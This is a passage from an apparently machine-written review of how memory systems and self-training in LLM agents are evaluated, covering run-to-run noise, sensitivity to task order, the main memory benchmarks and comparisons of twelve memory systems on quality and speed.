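Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for self-training in *Phantom Gains*, an audit published in August. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds, which changes its weights instead of giving it a text memory. But counting which problems a model starts or stops solving raises the same difficulty in both cases, so they ran the same tests on an untrained copy.

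With one answer per problem on 200 mathematics problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. With 128 answers per problem, those counts fell to zero and one. Although the program always chose the most probable token, the single answers varied, mainly because the server processed many requests together. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

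A common measure of new ability did no better. It counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training and solved at least once afterward. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 of 25 hard problems. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but the false rate was still 5.8% across 110 comparisons between untrained runs, so a single control run was not enough to show that the stricter rule worked. Xu and colleagues found that a stable estimate took nine baseline runs and that four were too few. They recommend pooling the baseline runs and testing each problem against the pool, a method that produced no false gains in 11 checks.

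Some changes were far too large to be noise. In a set of 1,163 problems, the model failed 106 that it had solved before one form of self-training, compared with about eight for the untrained copy. Its average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the same run. Another form of self-training was unstable, with 0.55 problems lost for each one gained in one training run and 1.53 in the next.

Evaluators of text memory can apply the same control by comparing several no-memory runs with one another. On MemDev-Bench, the net change of 4.6 points on harder problems is safer evidence than the 11.7% gained, because ordinary variation between runs adds to both gains and losses.

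### Task order and agreement between runs

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three sets of web tasks, with three runs per setting. Their no-memory agent, using GPT-5 mini, completed 55.3% of the WebArena tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had reported 53.9% on the same tasks with ReasoningBank and an older model. A memory system that added nothing to the GPT-5 mini agent's performance would therefore still have beaten the published score.

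On the full set of WebArena tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised success by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered success by 4.5 points. The usual order starts with tasks that the no-memory agent completed about 75% of the time and moves on to tasks that it completed less than 40% of the time. In that order, the agent may have stored sound lessons before it reached the tasks it often failed. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on VisualWebArena, a related set of tasks that involve images.

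One error spread widely through memory. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere, which is usually wrong for a journey by road. The estimate occasionally passed, and the agent stored the method. The earlier it stored the method, the more often it used the formula later. This happened even though the researchers had given the memory-writing model the true result of each task. Also giving it the scoring rules, browser errors and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the performance lost when the tasks were shuffled.

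Memory also tended to make results vary more from run to run. The spread in success rates grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. This pattern is only suggestive, because three runs give a rough estimate of spread and each baseline was used in two comparisons.

Few studies measure whether memory changes how consistently an agent handles the same task across runs. Ye and colleagues compared the success rates of whole runs, which can match even when the agent solves different tasks each time. *SubtleMemory* (2026) compared results on individual questions by rebuilding and retesting six memory systems on two users' histories. The two runs agreed on 91% to 96% of questions, and overall accuracy changed by an average of only 0.85 points. These figures don't show whether the systems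 were more stable than an agent without memory. The puzzle experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing memory's effect on consistency. Memory left average success almost unchanged but made some puzzles reliably solvable and others impossible.

### What the main benchmarks measure

*LongMemEval* (2024) contains 500 questions about long conversation histories with an assistant. It tests whether a system can find a fact, combine facts from several sessions, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact, and decline to answer when the history lacks the information. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model, and the version of the test.

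*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds information to an agent in pieces. Its four parts test retrieval, learning a task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and replacing old facts with new ones. Agents are still weak at the last of these. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods with Qwen3-32B. The best score on retrieval was 82%, from simply putting the full history in the context, but the best score on conflicting facts was only 24%.

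*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that ordinary scoring overstates performance because it doesn't penalize answers that mix current facts with outdated ones. Adding a penalty for such answers changed the ranking of memory systems.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 701 tasks in which an agent has to act on what it remembers. Each task is divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. An agent might buy a camera in one session and a compatible lens in the next. Other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, and working through proofs in mathematics and physics.

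Averaged over these areas, the agents completed between 9% and 20% of tasks. GPT-5 mini completed 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems, 16% with the full history, and 20% with a simple similarity search over stored text. No agent completed a travel task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the travel constraints with the full history, compared with only 12% to 15% with two of the memory systems.

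Smaller models may do too badly for MemoryArena to distinguish between memory designs. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), an agent using Qwen3-8B scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on travel planning with every memory method tested. None of these MemoryArena results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

### Twelve memory systems compared

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest comparison of designs. It covers 12 memory systems and two controls (the full history and a plain similarity search) on 11 datasets. Two of the researchers work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, one of the systems compared.

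No system did best on every test. Zep, which stores facts and their dates as a graph, scored highest on LongMemEval, at 48%. MemOS gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. On a test of database operations, keeping the full history produced the most exact matches, while MemoChat completed the most tasks.

The better designs could be very slow. The table shows the average time per query, including the time to build the memory, and a combined score for answer quality on LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

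| System | Quality (0–100) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 48.3 | 3.7 |
| MemTree | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| MemoryOS | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| Cognee | over 84 | 116.5 |
| Zep | over 84 | 155.1 |

Zhou and colleagues also changed one part of a system at a time. LightMem scored 38.9 on LoCoMo when it stored the user's exact words, 38.6 when it kept the wording but removed filler, and 15.6 when it stored summaries. On LongMemEval, however, removing filler lost most of the exact details, and the share of answers containing the right text fell from 26.0% to 10.7%.

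These results support keeping raw text, but the ranking of systems is less certain. The study gives single scores without margins of error, and some settings mattered more than the choice of system. MemOS scored 40.8 on LoCoMo with its fast method of writing entries but 5.0 with its more selective one. Its results also did not carry over to coding. On MemDev-Bench, with a long project history, MemOS solved 35.3% of the harder problems, the same as without memory.

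### Whether recall predicts success on later tasks

High scores on questions about past conversations are a poor guide to success on dependent tasks. In the results of Chen, Gu and colleagues, the ten methods' LoCoMo scores have a correlation of 0.07 with their MemoryArena scores for shopping and −0.20 for travel. Noise could hide a moderate relationship, because most of the methods' scores on these tasks were too close to tell apart.

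A memory system that recalls conversations well may still recall an agent's own actions poorly. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask questions about an agent's trajectories, such as which action made a later one possible. They report that memory systems often do better than giving the agent its full history on conversation benchmarks, but worse on many long agent tasks. For example, a system called SimpleMem answered 57% of the questions in LoCoMo, a conversation benchmark, but only 8% to 18% of those in AMA-Bench. When Chen, Gu and colleagues inspected what SimpleMem had stored, they found enough information to answer only 35% of a sample of AMA-Bench questions. Another system, PlugMem, had stored enough to answer 98%, but its search failed to find most of that information.

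Even perfect recall would not be enough, because an agent can still fail to combine what it remembers into a complete solution. He et al. gave an agent the correct results of all earlier sessions, with short descriptions of how to reach them. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, but only from 1% to about 3% in shopping and from 0% to 5% in travel.

Questions also make memory look easier to use than it is, because they tell the agent that there is something to remember. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) uses requests that give no such hint. For example, a user asks for a small latte for pickup, and the agent has to recall which café the user prefers. The benchmark includes a task only if a test agent passes it twice with the relevant history and fails it twice without it. This filter shows that memory is necessary for the task, but it excludes tasks on which memory could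 only do harm.

The researchers work at Mem0, whose memory system scored highest with two of the three models they tested. With the third, Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, a competitor, Honcho, came first, with 36% against 32%. The best memory system for one agent may not be the best for another, so the shop would have to test candidates with its own model, program and cases.
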